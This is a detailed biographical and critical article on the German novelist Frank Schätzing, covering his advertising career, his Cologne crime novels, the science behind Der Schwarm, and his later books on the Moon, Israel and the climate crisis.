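# Frank Schätzing: from Cologne advertising to bestselling thrillers about science and AI

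## How did a Cologne advertising man become a novelist?

Frank Schätzing is a German novelist, born in Cologne on 28 May 1957. He became internationally known with *Der Schwarm* (*The Swarm*, 2004), a thriller about the ocean, and in 2018 he published *Die Tyrannei des Schmetterlings* (The Tyranny of the Butterfly), a novel about artificial intelligence. He is best known for science thrillers, suspense novels that start with something scientists have measured or built and then add a step that nobody has taken. These novels get the details right enough for an informed reader to follow along, which makes readers willing to believe the added step that creates the suspense.

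Schätzing was 46 when *Der Schwarm* came out. By then he had spent most of his working life in advertising and had published four novels and a volume of short stories with a Cologne crime publisher. Nearly all of this fiction was set in his home city.

### Copywriter and agency founder

Accounts of his training differ. The London Speaker Bureau's *Frank Schätzing* has him studying communication before he went into advertising. Profiles from Deutsche Telekom and the online shop jpc, both also titled *Frank Schätzing*, give the same subject, with jpc using the German name of the university discipline, *Kommunikationswissenschaften*. All three leave out where he studied. A fourth profile with the same title, on the website about the writer Curt Bloch, names the West German Academy of Advertising.

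These versions may both be true. An advertising academy teaches practical communication, so a biographer could easily have described his training there as communication studies. But none of the four accounts connects the two, so it remains unclear whether he took one course or two. The academy is the more specific claim and perhaps the more likely one. The evidence does not establish that he has a university degree.

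Schätzing began as a copywriter, and Deutsche Telekom names two of his employers, the international agencies BMZ and DDB. He rose to creative director, responsible for an agency's ideas, texts and pictures. After several years in that role, he founded an agency called Intevi in Cologne. The London Speaker Bureau says he founded it with friends, whom a newer version of its biography calls partners. The Encyclopedia.com entry *Schätzing, Frank 1957–* lists him as Intevi's owner and president, which seems slightly inconsistent with having co-founders. None of these accounts gives a founding year.

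Schätzing became a novelist without leaving advertising. According to *Frank Schätzing*, by Germany's international broadcaster DW, he was still creative director of a Cologne agency during his three years of research for *Der Schwarm*. He therefore most likely wrote all five earlier books while working at an agency.

### Which novel came first

Schätzing had been writing since the 1980s without publishing his work, and in the early 1990s he wrote novellas and satires. His first published book was the historical novel *Tod und Teufel* (*Death and the Devil*), published by Emons in 1995. The crime novel *Mordshunger* followed in 1996. Its title means "ravenous appetite" and plays on *Mord*, the German word for murder. Many readers assumed that he had written the two novels in that order, and the assumption still appears in some reference works.

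Schätzing clarified in a preface to the 2006 edition of *Mordshunger* that it was his first novel. He finished it on 22 March 1991 and wrote *Tod und Teufel* three years later. *Mordshunger* stayed in a desk drawer in the meantime because he had become more interested in the Middle Ages. He gave the exact date because new readers in 2006 could have mistaken the reissue for the successor to *Der Schwarm*.

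After finishing a novel, Schätzing left it in a drawer. At least four years passed before he published one, so he did not go straight from an advertising agency to a bestseller.

Schätzing first published with emons Verlag, which Hermann-Josef Emons founded in Cologne in 1984. Frankfurt Rights, in *emons Verlag*, now counts more than 80 regional crime series on the firm's list. Much of the appeal of these novels is their setting, in streets and pubs that readers know. In a 2007 preface to *Keine Angst*, Schätzing calls Emons the inventor of the *Köln-Krimi*, the Cologne crime novel, and mentions dozens of local writers who have contributed to the series. Through such a series, an unknown author with a day job could find local readers before he was known in the rest of Germany.

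### A murder at the cathedral

*Tod und Teufel* takes place over five days, from 10 to 14 September 1260. The archbishop and the citizens of Cologne are fighting for control of the city, by legal and illegal means, while masons work on the cathedral. Jacop the Fox, a thief and vagabond, has little interest in the archbishop's politics and is after his apples. According to Schweitzer Online's *Tod und Teufel*, he is sitting in an apple tree when he sees a black shadow push the cathedral's master builder off the scaffolding. The shadow sees him too. Everyone Jacop tells is soon dead, and he takes refuge with a hard-drinking cleric, Jaspar, and Jaspar's clever niece Richmodis. By then, both the killer and a group of conspirators are after him.

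The dead man is Gerhard Morart, the cathedral's architect. Schätzing took Morart's death in 1260 and the quarrel between archbishop and city from history, and invented the murderer, the witness and the motive. For Cologne readers, the result is a secret history of the city's most familiar building. A science thriller works in a similar way, inventing a cause that nobody can check for an established fact, though the fact comes from a laboratory rather than a chronicle.

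The book became a bestseller in the region and later, the London Speaker Bureau reports, in the whole country. The bureau gives no sales figures or dates, and a speakers' agency has good reason to present an author's success favourably. Goldmann, a Munich paperback publisher, released new editions of his other Emons titles in 2006 and 2007, after *Der Schwarm* had made him well known, so some readers across the country must have discovered the early books only after that novel.

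English-language reviewers also came to *Tod und Teufel* out of order, through a 2007 translation. *Schätzing, Frank 1957–* collects their reviews, which disagree about the history. Jennifer Baker, in *Booklist*, warned that readers who wanted suspense would not have the patience for a history lesson, while Laurel Bliss, in *Library Journal*, found the historical passages entertaining. *Kirkus Reviews* complained of a choppy narrative and lacklustre characters, but *Publishers Weekly* praised the action. Because these reviewers were judging a translation of a twelve-year-old book, their opinions do little to explain why it became popular in Cologne. They do show a difficulty with thrillers built on research, which have to interrupt the story to explain things, and readers differ a good deal in how long they will wait. Emons Verlag (2025) still sells the book, now as the first part of a trilogy,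 which Schätzing resumed in 2024 with *Helden* (Heroes).

### Restaurants, the Gulf War and a pork knuckle

*Mordshunger* is the most local of the novels. Its detective, Inspector Romanus Cüpper, is a glutton who first appears walking along the Rhine at midnight in the rain, carrying a cucumber that his girlfriend gave him as an insult when she moved out. He eats it and feels better. Cüpper dines in real Cologne restaurants, and several of the city's chefs devised recipes for the book, so readers could use it as a restaurant guide and cookbook. By 2006 barely half of the restaurants survived, so for the reissue Schätzing had Cüpper eat at new ones and added new recipes at the back. He did not change the plot or add mobile phones, whose absence had puzzled him on rereading until he remembered what 1991 was like.

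*Die dunkle Seite* (The Dark Side, 1997) still has a Cologne detective, Vera Gemini, but the cause of the crime now lies far from Cologne. According to Schweitzer Online's plot outline, an apparently harmless businessman is killed with great cruelty in 1999, then two years in the future. The murder looks like the work of a madman, but Gemini finds a logic in it that leads back to the last days of the 1991 Gulf War and a secret buried in the Kuwaiti desert.

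The thirteen stories in *Keine Angst* (No Fear) date from 1995 to 1997 and return to Cologne's underworld, puppet theatre and celebrities. "Ertappt!" (Caught!) relied so heavily on local notables of the nineties that Schätzing had to add a key to their initials for the 2007 edition. The three-page "Wollust" (Lust) describes feverish desire for a naked, suntanned beauty on a table, who turns out in the last line to be a grilled pork knuckle.

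Reference works give conflicting dates for two of the books. *Keine Angst* is listed under both 1997 and 1999, but 1997 is more likely because its ISBN is only three places after that of *Die dunkle Seite*. The Encyclopedia.com entry dates the next novel, *Lautlos*, to 2000 in its text and 2002 in its list of works. The 2000 date is probably right, because the novel's ISBN comes before one that Emons used for an audiobook in 2001.

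### What he has said about his method

The preface to *Keine Angst* contains Schätzing's fullest account of how he worked in these years. He describes a Macedonian sculptor, famous for a marble lion, who chisels away everything that does not look like a lion. Schätzing says he writes novels the same way. He starts with a block of information and knocks pieces off it, often for many months, until a plot takes shape, and he thinks of this as uncovering the plot more than inventing it. He believes that knowledge comes from deliberately destroying information and that a heap of facts is not knowledge. Most of the discarded pieces are rubbish, but a few of the larger ones contain a small story, and those stories became *Keine Angst*.

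Schätzing does the research first and develops the story from it, which is the right order for a science thriller. He may not have cut much material, though. In the preface to *Mordshunger*, he lists his novels at 448, 512, about 600, 704 and, for *Der Schwarm*, nearly 1,000 pages.

Schätzing does not mention advertising in either preface, even when he discusses his short sentences, which a copywriter's practice in reducing a long briefing to a line could help explain. He says only that the sentences in *Mordshunger* are among the shortest he has ever written and that he still likes most of them.

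### *Lautlos* and the summit

In *Lautlos* (Silent, 2000), Schätzing turned to world politics but kept the Cologne setting of the *Köln-Krimi*. The novel is set around the G8 summit held in the city in June 1999, when the leaders of seven large industrial democracies and Russia met just as the Kosovo war ended. NATO had bombed Yugoslavia for eleven weeks over its treatment of the Kosovo Albanians, until the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milošević, gave in. Bill Clinton, Boris Yeltsin and Tony Blair all came to Cologne, which was full of police and secret services.

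The plot begins seven months earlier, at a monastery, where an elderly Serbian nationalist hires a man called Mirko to organise an attack. The old man wants an all-Serbian team, but Mirko says the best people are in Northern Ireland and promises only that the leader will be Serbian. In June the Irish physicist and bestselling author Liam O'Connor lands in Cologne for a reading tour and recognises an IRA man disguised as a workman at the airport. Blair is due the next day, so O'Connor suspects that he is the target and investigates with help from his German publisher's press officer. Then somebody shoots the IRA man. The group's real plan is a high-tech attack on the American president.

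Much of the research is visible in the novel. Before the first chapter is a plan of Cologne Bonn Airport with thirteen numbered locations, down to the noise-protection hangar and the police station. The monastery scene, however, contains an anachronism. It is dated 20 November 1998, but the two men discuss the Rambouillet peace talks, which the mediating governments did not call until the end of January 1999.

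The more interesting preparation is the four-page introduction to *Lautlos*, in which Schätzing argues that people remember the wars television covered. They remember the 1990s as a decade with two wars, the Gulf and Kosovo, he writes, although well over a hundred nations took part in armed conflicts and millions died. Viewers have come to measure an event by its airtime, and so they confuse what interests them with what matters. The Gulf War held their attention because burning oil wells threatened everyone, and Kosovo did because of a new idea, the "war of values". Schätzing is suspicious of that idea because, if values justify a war, whoever has the most weapons decides which values count.

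Up to this point it could be a newspaper essay that a reader could check or dispute. Then, in the same sober tone, he introduces "the incident", which happened during the Cologne summit and never reached the press. Most of those involved are dead, and the governments prefer silence. Since the media did not report it, he says, it did not take place, and the novel tells its story. The device works well because readers who have just agreed that most of what happens never appears on television can hardly object that this didn't either. Though a novelist is allowed to do this, taken literally it is also how conspiracy theories work, by treating a lack of evidence as a sign of a cover-up.

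*Lautlos* is close to a science thriller. It has a scientist as its hero, an advanced weapon, and a plot that goes one step beyond the recorded facts of a real situation. But that situation is diplomatic, and the London Speaker Bureau classes the book as a political thriller. Schätzing won the KölnLiteratur Prize in 2002. He took his next novel to a different Cologne publisher, Kiepenheuer & Witsch, and talked to marine biologists for it.

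## Why did "Der Schwarm" succeed, and how sound is its science?

*Der Schwarm* came out in the spring of 2004, and most of its action takes place off the coasts of Norway and Canada and in the Greenland Sea. Its English translator, Sally-Ann Spencer, estimates in *News from an unknown universe* (2006) that the apocalyptic story fills no more than half the pages; much of the rest is science.

Critics usually call the book an eco-thriller. In the Goethe-Institut's *Contemporary novels about climate change*, the literary scholar Gabriele Dürbeck says that an eco-thriller mixes science fiction, thriller and docufiction to depict an environmental disaster. It also teaches readers about the environment and contains a warning, even if the ending is happy. She counts *Der Schwarm* among the books that gave such fiction a mass readership in Germany, several years before the surge of climate novels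 that began around 2010. Readers have more reason to check the facts in a novel that sets out to inform and warn than in an ordinary thriller.

### From a worm to a wave

The story starts with incidents that seem unrelated. A fisherman vanishes off Peru. Whales off British Columbia begin to attack boats. In the Norwegian Sea, oil prospectors find strange worms across hundreds of square kilometres of seabed, and the biologist Sigur Johanson tries to identify them.

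The worms live on the continental slope, where the shallow seabed near the coast drops towards the deep ocean. The slope contains methane hydrate, an ice-like solid of water and methane that is stable only at low temperature and high pressure. The worms and bacteria break up the hydrate, which holds the sediment together, so the slope collapses. The slide sets off a tsunami that kills hundreds of thousands of people in northern Europe.

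Mirjam Gebauer points out in *When the Ocean Strikes Back* that the culprits could still be terrorists until about the middle of the book. The United States then gathers scientists and soldiers on an aircraft carrier in the Greenland Sea. Johanson argues that the attacks are deliberate and come from an unknown intelligent species in the deep sea, which humans have been poisoning and overfishing. He calls the species the yrr, after three letters he typed at random. Judith Li, the American general in charge, wants to exterminate the yrr with an altered version of their chemical signal. Johanson objects that this could destroy the ocean's ecosystem, and humanity with it.

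### Real slides and invented worms

Schätzing learned much of his geology at GEOMAR, a marine research institute in Kiel. Two of its scientists, Erwin Suess and Gerhard Bohrmann, advised him, and both appear in the novel, where Bohrmann's character explains to a school class how hydrate decays. Around 2002 Suess and Bohrmann described the same processes for general readers in *Brennendes Eis* (Burning Ice), so readers can compare the plot with what his advisers thought at the time.

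The physical part of the chain comes from them. Hydrate forms in the pores of the sediment and cements it. If the pressure falls or the temperature rises far enough, the hydrate breaks down into water and gas, which at a depth of 650 metres take up three times the hydrate's volume. Pressure then builds up in the pores, the sediment weakens, and gravity can pull it downhill.

Suess and Bohrmann's main example is the Storegga slide off southern Norway, which moved more than 5,600 cubic kilometres of seabed and left tsunami deposits in Norwegian fjords. They thought that gas from hydrate had probably triggered it, but wrote that nobody had direct evidence of decaying hydrate causing any slide. Researchers had only found traces of escaping gas and fluid near where slides had begun. The mechanism was therefore a respectable hypothesis in 2004, but the plot depends on it being true. Support for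 it has since weakened at Storegga, where Norwegian geologists who surveyed the area for a gas field considered an earthquake and sediment that glaciers had piled up quickly more important.

The worms are also based on a real animal. Antje Boetius, a deep-sea researcher who advised the later television series, confirms in *Berlin Expertin Antje Boetius* (Benedict, 2023) that ice worms exist. Schätzing invented their huge numbers and their ability to make a slope collapse.

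Microbes that consume methane also exist. Suess and Bohrmann describe tiny balls of about 100 such cells inside a shell of about 200 bacteria of another kind, with up to 100 million balls in a cubic centimetre of mud off Oregon. But these microbes make limestone as a by-product, which fills the pores and hardens the seabed further. Spencer writes that Schätzing only adds an army of hungry microbes to a known geological process. That addition is a small step in plotting but a larger departure from biology, because the real microbes help to cement the sediment that his microbes loosen.

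The novel reproduces many smaller facts accurately. For example, Dürbeck (2012), in *Popular Science and Apocalyptic Narrative in Frank Schätzing’s The Swarm*, quotes its line that methane boosts the greenhouse effect 30 times more than carbon dioxide. Suess and Bohrmann give the same figure per molecule.

Spencer's essay is a good guide to the other sea creatures, because she consulted scientists while translating the novel. The box jellyfish in the novel really can kill a person in under four minutes. Zebra mussels did travel from the Caspian Sea to the Great Lakes of North America, where more than 700,000 can crowd onto a square metre. Schätzing gave his mussels flagella, whip-like threads that let them swim and steer, so they block pipes faster. *Pfiesteria* is the microbe that makes the crabs so deadly, but by 2006 researchers disagreed about how toxic it was.

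The yrr also shut down the Gulf Stream with a pipeline of water from an undersea volcano. The pipeline is fantasy, but scientists do worry that fresh meltwater could make the surface water of the North Atlantic too light to sink, which would weaken the ocean's circulation.

Marine scientists have been fairly relaxed about these liberties. Peter Herzig, GEOMAR's director, said in Deutscher Meerespreis that Schätzing really wanted to understand how everything fits together, and that he was right to blur reality and fiction afterwards. MARUM's *Unknown Deep Sea*, from the Bremen institute where Bohrmann now works, says that reality and fiction are not always easy to separate in the novel. This is a drawback for readers without scientific training, because the swimming mussels and the four-minute jellyfish appear side by side.

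### A mind made of cells

The yrr are Schätzing's first long treatment of a non-human intelligence, fourteen years before the machine in *Die Tyrannei des Schmetterlings*. They are single cells that think only when they join. The collective is a jelly that constantly changes shape, divides and reunites, and its cells communicate through chemical signals called pheromones.

The yrr differ from humans most in their memory. People store what they learn in their brains, and it dies with them unless they have told somebody or written it down. A yrr cell stores knowledge in its own DNA, which mutates very quickly. The cells then synchronise what they have stored, so they all learn of any useful discovery one of them makes. The yrr also remember their ancestors' experience, and a character in the novel supposes that they have been collecting knowledge since they became conscious at the start of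 the Jurassic, 200 million years ago.

The yrr also lack individuals in the human sense. The collective outlives every cell, so it can plan over very long periods without personal ambition or fear of death. It destroys defective cells. This may have a biological rationale, since DNA that mutates fast enough to record new knowledge would also corrupt the old, and the swarm needs some way to remove bad copies. Biologists know of cells that signal to each other and colonies that act as a unit, but they know of no cell or colony that reasons with knowledge stored in its genes.

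Schätzing wanted his aliens to be stranger than Hollywood's. His character Samantha Crowe, modelled on the astronomer Jill Tarter, complains that films show aliens as monsters or saints and never as truly different. In *Das Leben ein Schwarm*, Eva Horn reads the swarm in such fiction as the complete opposite of human beings in organisation, thought and perception. Gebauer finds the yrr morally neutral, since they want humans gone because humans are wrecking their habitat, not to punish anyone.

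The yrr's bodies are stranger than their reasoning, though. The scientists guess that the yrr have studied people, considered coming to terms with them and concluded, as a human general could have, that it would be hopeless.

The ending makes better use of the difference. The journalist Karen Weaver takes a small submarine into the depths and releases a corpse full of the yrr's natural pheromone. The attacks stop because the yrr detect their own kind's signal coming from a human body, not because anyone has persuaded them.

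In this scene, Weaver is overwhelmed by the beauty of the swarm's "queen", and Dürbeck thinks the novel drifts from analysis into a kind of religion. Submitting to a superior organism is not much of an environmental policy for a democracy. The epilogue asks people to rethink their place on the planet, but Dürbeck finds the appeal abstract because no political or social story supports it.

Jonathan McCalmont makes a harsher objection in his review for the online magazine Strange Horizons. He argues that people have an obvious reason to stop polluting if pollution sets off natural processes that endanger them. But in the novel an intelligent enemy, the yrr, chooses to kill them, so going green starts to look like appeasement. He thinks the yrr are to blame because they were free to look for a more civilised solution.

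That last step assumes a mind much like ours, which Schätzing was trying to avoid. But McCalmont is right that the invention weakens the warning. Overfishing has real consequences that no pheromone can stop, and readers may find a hostile swarm easier to imagine than a slow decline in fish.

### A bestseller before and after the tsunami

By April 2005, about a year after publication, *Der Schwarm* had sold more than 700,000 copies in Germany, according to a newspaper report excerpted in ArtsJournal's *German Author Accused Of Plagiarism*. The jacket text quoted in BookWyrm's *The Swarm* puts German sales at 1.5 million. Total sales had passed four million around the time of the German Ocean Award in 2011, and in October 2018 DW put them at about 4.5 million, with translations into 27 languages. Most of the sales therefore came in the first seven years. A ZDF press kit from June 2022 gives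 4.5 million for Germany alone, probably by mistake, since Kiepenheuer & Witsch's *Der Schwarm* gives a total only slightly higher.

Schätzing did not care much for science at school. Spencer traces his interest to Stephen Hawking's *A Brief History of Time*, which explains the universe in words and a single equation. (She says he read it in his mid-twenties, but it came out in 1988, when he was about 30.) Schätzing explains science in a similar way. Dürbeck shows how he has characters discuss isotopes and greenhouse gases in restaurants and taxis, often in cheeky language, so that the reader learns along with whoever asked the obvious question.

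DW reports that Schätzing was also determined to design the whole presentation of *Der Schwarm*, including the cover, the marketing strategy and the audiobook narration. His experience as a creative director gave him an advantage over most novelists in this work, though it is impossible to say how many extra copies this sold.

Literary critics were less impressed. Gebauer cites two early responses in German newspapers. Peter Körte compared Schätzing to Roland Emmerich, the director of *Independence Day*, and Robin Detje called the book "surrogate literature for technocrats". Other reviewers complained of flat characters. Gebauer replies that the novel should be judged alongside disaster films, and that it looks far from simple in that company. This is fair to Schätzing's intentions, since he has said that he writes books he would like to see on screen, but it does not answer the complaint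 about flat characters.

On 26 December 2004, an earthquake off Sumatra caused a tsunami that killed well over 200,000 people around the Indian Ocean. Few Germans had thought much about tsunamis before, and the popular "Der Schwarm" had just described one in detail. DW writes that the catastrophe turned Schätzing's "literary foreshadowing into a bitter reality". According to Gebauer, people in the German debate began to treat him as an environmental expert.

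The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami showed that Schätzing had described such a wave well. It did not confirm his theory of the cause, because neither methane hydrate nor a collapsing slope had set it off. The disaster must have brought him readers, but the book had already won a major prize.

A story soon spread that the novel had saved lives. The report in ArtsJournal credits it with saving several German holidaymakers, who knew from the book that the sea draws back before the wave arrives. Spencer repeats this as fact, McCalmont adds "allegedly", and Gebauer says only that people have claimed it. None of them names a survivor, though Gebauer cites a Swiss magazine article from 2013. The story is plausible, because the sea did retreat first on some beaches.

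### The prizes

Deutsche Telekom, MDWiki and the bookseller's page Terrashop's *The Swarm* between them list five prizes from the first two years.

| Year | Prize | Awarding body |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Corine, fiction category | Bavarian branch of the German book trade association |
| 2005 | German Science Fiction Prize | Science Fiction Club Deutschland |
| 2005 | Kurd-Laßwitz-Preis | Professionals in German-language science fiction, by vote |
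| 2005 | Goldene Feder (Golden Feather) | Bauer publishing group |
| 2005 | German Crime Fiction Prize, national category | Bochum crime fiction archive |
| 2011 | German Ocean Award | GEOMAR and Deutsche Bank |

In 2007 Schätzing won the Premio Bancarella, an Italian booksellers' prize, for the Italian translation of *Tod und Teufel*, though reference works sometimes list it among the awards for *Der Schwarm*.

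Schätzing received the German Ocean Award for explaining marine science to the public, including through the novel. At the ceremony in Kiel on 23 May 2011, the science journalist Karsten Schwanke said that without *Der Schwarm* hardly anyone outside research would know what gas hydrates are. Herzig said the book had brought GEOMAR "unheard-of fame". Because the institute benefited in this way, its praise is good evidence of the book's publicity value but not a neutral assessment of its accuracy.

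### The plagiarism charge

In April 2005 the marine biologist and science journalist Thomas Orthmann filed a criminal complaint against Schätzing for breach of copyright. Orthmann said that dozens of passages in *Der Schwarm* matched his writings word for word, and accused Schätzing of "plundering" his scientific website. Schätzing and his publisher rejected the charge, saying he had done ordinary research. On 7 April the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* ran an interview about the affair under the headline "Kann denn Recherche Sünde sein?" (Can research be a sin?).

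Copyright protects an author's wording, not facts. A novelist who explains hydrate will inevitably repeat what specialists have written, but "ordinary research" would not really be a defense for copying dozens of passages verbatim.

The public prosecutor dropped the investigation in November 2005, and Schätzing agreed to acknowledge Orthmann in the next edition. He was not convicted, but the outcome leaves open how closely he had followed Orthmann's text. The promised acknowledgement suggests that he had used the material and that the long list of experts in the first edition should have included Orthmann. The accusation continued after the investigation ended. In a review that mentions a film from 2006, McCalmont still describes a plagiarism case as pending.

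### More books and a television quarrel

Schätzing had far more research than even *Der Schwarm* could hold. He told the EU-China Literary Festival that he had planned a book of 50 or 60 pages, then felt like writing a complete history of marine evolution and had to warn his publisher that it would be ten times as thick. The result was *Nachrichten aus einem unbekannten Universum* (News from an Unknown Universe, 2006). According to Spencer, Schätzing also wrote it because readers had trouble telling the facts in *Der Schwarm* from the fiction.

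In the opening pages, Schätzing calls the book a thriller, rather than a textbook or a manifesto, because the history of the planet is full of unexpected turns. He also argues, in Gebauer's summary, that people already know enough to avoid many modern disasters but fail to prepare out of ignorance and short-sightedness. The magazine *Bild der Wissenschaft* named it the best science book of 2006. He later made *Universum der Ozeane* (Universe of the Oceans), a three-part documentary for the German public broadcaster ZDF, and in 2021 published a second nonfiction bestseller, this one on the climate.

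The actress Uma Thurman and the German producers Ica and Michael Souvignier bought the film rights to *Der Schwarm* in May 2006. Hodder, the British publisher, expected a release in 2010, and later reports said 2015, but no film appeared. ZDF and its partners instead made an eight-part series, with an estimated budget of €40 million, and showed it in February and March 2023. They replaced the American military task force with a small group of scientists who set out alone, funded by a Japanese philanthropist. At the end, a young biologist injects herself with yrr cells and goes into the sea to meet the swarm. W&V's *"Der Schwarm" demnächst bei den Briten* reports that the series sold well abroad, with buyers in Britain and Spain.

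Schätzing's role in the series is not entirely clear. According to the ZDF press kit, he and the producer Frank Doelger updated the story, and he is listed among those on stage at a presentation in Berlin in June 2022. The Berlinale's credits for *Der Schwarm* name four other people as screenwriters and mention him only as the author of the novel. By 15 February 2023, four days before the premiere at the Berlin film festival, he had publicly complained that the series had more in common with Rosamunde Pilcher, whose romances ZDF has been filming for decades, than with his novel.

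## What did he write about after "Der Schwarm"?

Schätzing changed his subject with nearly every book after *Der Schwarm*. He wrote about the Moon in 2009, Israel in 2014, artificial intelligence in 2018 and the climate in 2021, and then went back to the Middle Ages. Around 2022 he told the EU-China International Literary Festival that authors should never try to write what they think people might like. He said that any market research institute would have warned him against writing a novel about intelligent single cells, but that readers bought it because it was new.

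He also called *Der Schwarm* his shadow. He had worked on the television series with Frank Doelger for about a year before withdrawing, which helps explain why he is not credited as a screenwriter.

### A hotel on the Moon

*Limit* (2009) is a 1,328-page science thriller set in May 2025. According to jpc's blurb, the Earth's energy supply seems secure because the United States mines helium-3 on the Moon. A private conglomerate, Orley Enterprises, has revolutionised spaceflight, and Americans and Chinese are racing to stake their claims.

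The head of the company, Julian Orley, takes a party of wealthy guests up in a space elevator to the first hotel on the Moon. He hopes they will invest in his business, according to a reader's summary in LibraryThing's *Limit*. Meanwhile, a detective in Shanghai, Owen Jericho, is looking for a missing dissident. Kiepenheuer & Witsch's *Limit* describes a secret society, Hydra, that is behind both stories and has its own plans for the Earth and the Moon. The danger is entirely human this time. The world depends on fuel from the Moon and on one company to deliver it, which gives saboteurs an obvious target.

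The idea of mining helium-3 is older than the novel. Helium-3 is a rare form of helium that the solar wind has been depositing in lunar soil for billions of years. Earth's magnetic field and atmosphere keep it from reaching the ground here. A fusion reactor could in principle combine it with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Most of the energy would be released as fast protons, and because protons carry an electric charge, engineers could turn some of that energy directly into electricity. The reactor would also produce far fewer of the neutrons that make its walls radioactive.

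But the fuel has to be several times hotter than the mixture most fusion researchers use, and nobody has a working power station for even that mixture. The helium is also very thinly spread. In soil with ten parts per billion, a mining company would have to process 100 million tonnes to get one tonne of it. Schätzing supposes that engineers have solved these problems within 16 years.

Nobody was mining the Moon in May 2025, although that month the American start-up Interlune agreed to sell the US Department of Energy three litres of lunar helium-3, for delivery by 2029. Three litres of the gas weigh less than half a gram. Much of the demand for helium-3 comes from people who want to cool quantum computers.

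The space elevator is further off. Its cabins would replace rockets by climbing a cable from the equator to a point more than 36,000 kilometres up, with a counterweight to hold the cable taut. No manufacturer can make a strong enough material in anything like that length.

Schätzing did better with commercial spaceflight. When *Limit* came out, Elon Musk's company SpaceX had reached orbit only twice, with a small rocket. By 2024 it was making about half of the world's orbital launches. In February of that year, another American company, Intuitive Machines, put the first private lander on the Moon, though it tipped over. Nobody has built a hotel there yet. The race between the United States and China is also real, but in 2025 both were still preparing to send people to the Moon, where nobody had walked since 1972.

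Schätzing told the festival that forecasts fail because planners can develop tomorrow's technology but cannot feel about it as tomorrow's people will, so they assume that people will keep wanting what they want today. He thinks the best science fiction writers can put themselves into the minds of future people. *Limit* does not fit this theory well. He got the engineering wrong but was roughly right about what governments and billionaires would want in 2025, mostly because they still wanted what they had wanted in 2009.

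The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Schätzing, Frank* calls the near future in *Limit* "complexly delineated", and much of the novel's length comes from Schätzing's research. Norbert Preining admires this research in his blog post *Frank Schätzing – Limit*. He guesses that Schätzing has read more about Chinese urban development, African politics, energy and the future internet than the average student.

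Some amateur reviewers found the book slow. One on Goodreads complained in 2021 that it takes too long to get going, and one on LibraryThing found it long-winded, with a plot that moves "at glacial speed". About two thirds of the nearly 5,000 ratings on Goodreads are four or five stars, but readers who gave up on the book may not have rated it.

### The author on stage

Schätzing also presents his books in live shows that are only partly readings. In March 2010 he brought *Limit* to the Liederhalle, a concert hall in Stuttgart. The critic Wolfgang Tischer, who runs a German literary website, attended, and his headline for *LIMIT live mit Frank Schätzing* (Tischer, 2010) described the evening as a journey from Steve Jobs via Joachim Bublath to Mario Barth.

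Jobs presented Apple's new products on a large, nearly empty stage. Bublath is a physicist who explained science on German television for many years, and Barth is a comedian who fills stadiums with jokes about his girlfriend. So the show seems to have begun like a product launch, continued as a popular science lecture and ended close to stand-up comedy. A literary critic is unlikely to mean the comparison with Barth as a compliment.

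Tischer starts his report in the foyer, where a surprised acquaintance asks why he has come. He had probably just told her what he thought of *Limit*. In *Mann auf dem Mond*, his review from the previous December, Tischer (2009) had remarked that the novel went straight to the top of the bestseller list almost like a law of nature, and asked in the headline where Schätzing's own limit was.

The format makes sense for a former creative director used to selling ideas to a room of people who had not studied them. An hour of reading aloud would also cover very little of a 1,328-page novel.

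### A reporter in Israel

Like *Lautlos*, *Breaking News* (2014) is a political thriller that explores what people believe about wars they know only from the media. Elbphilharmonie's *Lesen ohne Atomstrom* describes the novel's hero, Tom Hagen, as a star reporter who is always at the front until he loses everything in one murderous night in Afghanistan. He later goes to Israel, needing a story to restore his career.

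A parallel family saga begins among Jewish settlers in Palestine under British rule. One of the boys in it is Ariel Sharon, the future general and prime minister, whose life Schätzing uses to tell Israel's history. Sharon fought in the 1948 war, was defence minister during the 1982 invasion of Lebanon, and in 2005 withdrew the Israeli settlers from Gaza after decades of promoting settlements. A severe stroke in January 2006 left him incapacitated until he died in January 2014, about two months before the novel came out.

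Schätzing takes the wars and the politics from the historical record and invents the story behind the stroke. Hagen pieces together a theory that somebody caused it, and what he finds soon puts him in danger. Schätzing had done much the same in *Tod und Teufel*, where he invented a murderer for an architect who died in 1260. The method is riskier with a politician whose family and opponents are still alive, especially in a region where conspiracy theories are already common. By making his hero a journalist who badly needs a scoop, Schätzing shows how such a theory comes about. But a thriller also needs the theory to be at least partly true, so Schätzing ends up rewarding Hagen for the kind of reporting that readers ought to distrust.

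In April 2014 Schätzing presented the novel at a Hamburg festival whose name means "reading without nuclear power". The Israeli writer Uri Avnery and Christof Siemes, a culture reporter for the weekly *Die Zeit*, joined him. The festival's announcement, written to attract an audience, praises the book for letting readers experience the roots of the Middle East conflict.

Avnery was a shrewd choice of partner for a German author writing about the founding of Israel, because he had lived through most of the history in the novel. He had emigrated from Germany as a boy in 1933, fought in the war of 1948, sat in the Israeli parliament and campaigned for decades for a Palestinian state.

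### The climate crisis as a thriller

Schätzing next planned another thriller but put it aside because he decided that he and his readers were already living in one. In *What If We Just Save the World?*, the English version of *Was, wenn wir einfach die Welt retten?*, Schätzing (2021) says that the title of this real-life thriller keeps changing, from Cold War to Pandemic to Climate Crisis. He promises to finish the one he put aside afterwards. At the festival he said more bluntly that he had had "a rude awakening", that people were destroying their homeland, and that he felt he had to do something. About four years after publishing a novel about a superintelligence, he called man-made climate change the greatest existential threat to the species.

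His comparison depends on how he distinguishes crime novels from thrillers. A crime novel begins with the murder and then restores order, which he thinks is why Germans find the genre so comforting. A thriller begins with ordinary life and takes it apart, and the threat remains at the end. Readers can normally escape it by closing the book, but they cannot escape the climate threat and so live in constant alarm. He does not blame them for protecting themselves by dealing with the visible danger and pushing the abstract one aside.

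As evidence, he cites the number of articles in the German media. Climate protection led in 2019 with 438,000 articles. In the first half of 2020 it had 127,000, far behind Covid-19 with 250,000. He describes this as a loss of more than 52 percent, but the 2019 total covers twelve months and the 2020 total only six. Half of the 2019 total is 219,000, which would make the fall about 42 percent. His figure could still be right if coverage was much heavier in the first half of 2019 than in the second.

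The third of the book's eight parts is written as a television thriller in "seasons", which match periods of years with degrees of warming. Season One covers 2015 to 2020 and one degree. Its hero is "you", a reporter at the Paris climate conference of December 2015, and much of it is dialogue in script form. A delegate says that the countries have made a binding agreement. When you ask what it binds them to, the answer is that they will aim to limit warming. A Greenpeace activist then points out that the world has already used up one of the permitted 1.5 degrees.

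Three years later you visit a physicist at a research station in Antarctica, who explains tipping points, the thresholds beyond which a system abruptly starts to develop differently and often cannot return. An overhunted species, for example, can recover until its numbers fall below a minimum, after which it dies out. Its extinction can then push other systems over their own thresholds.

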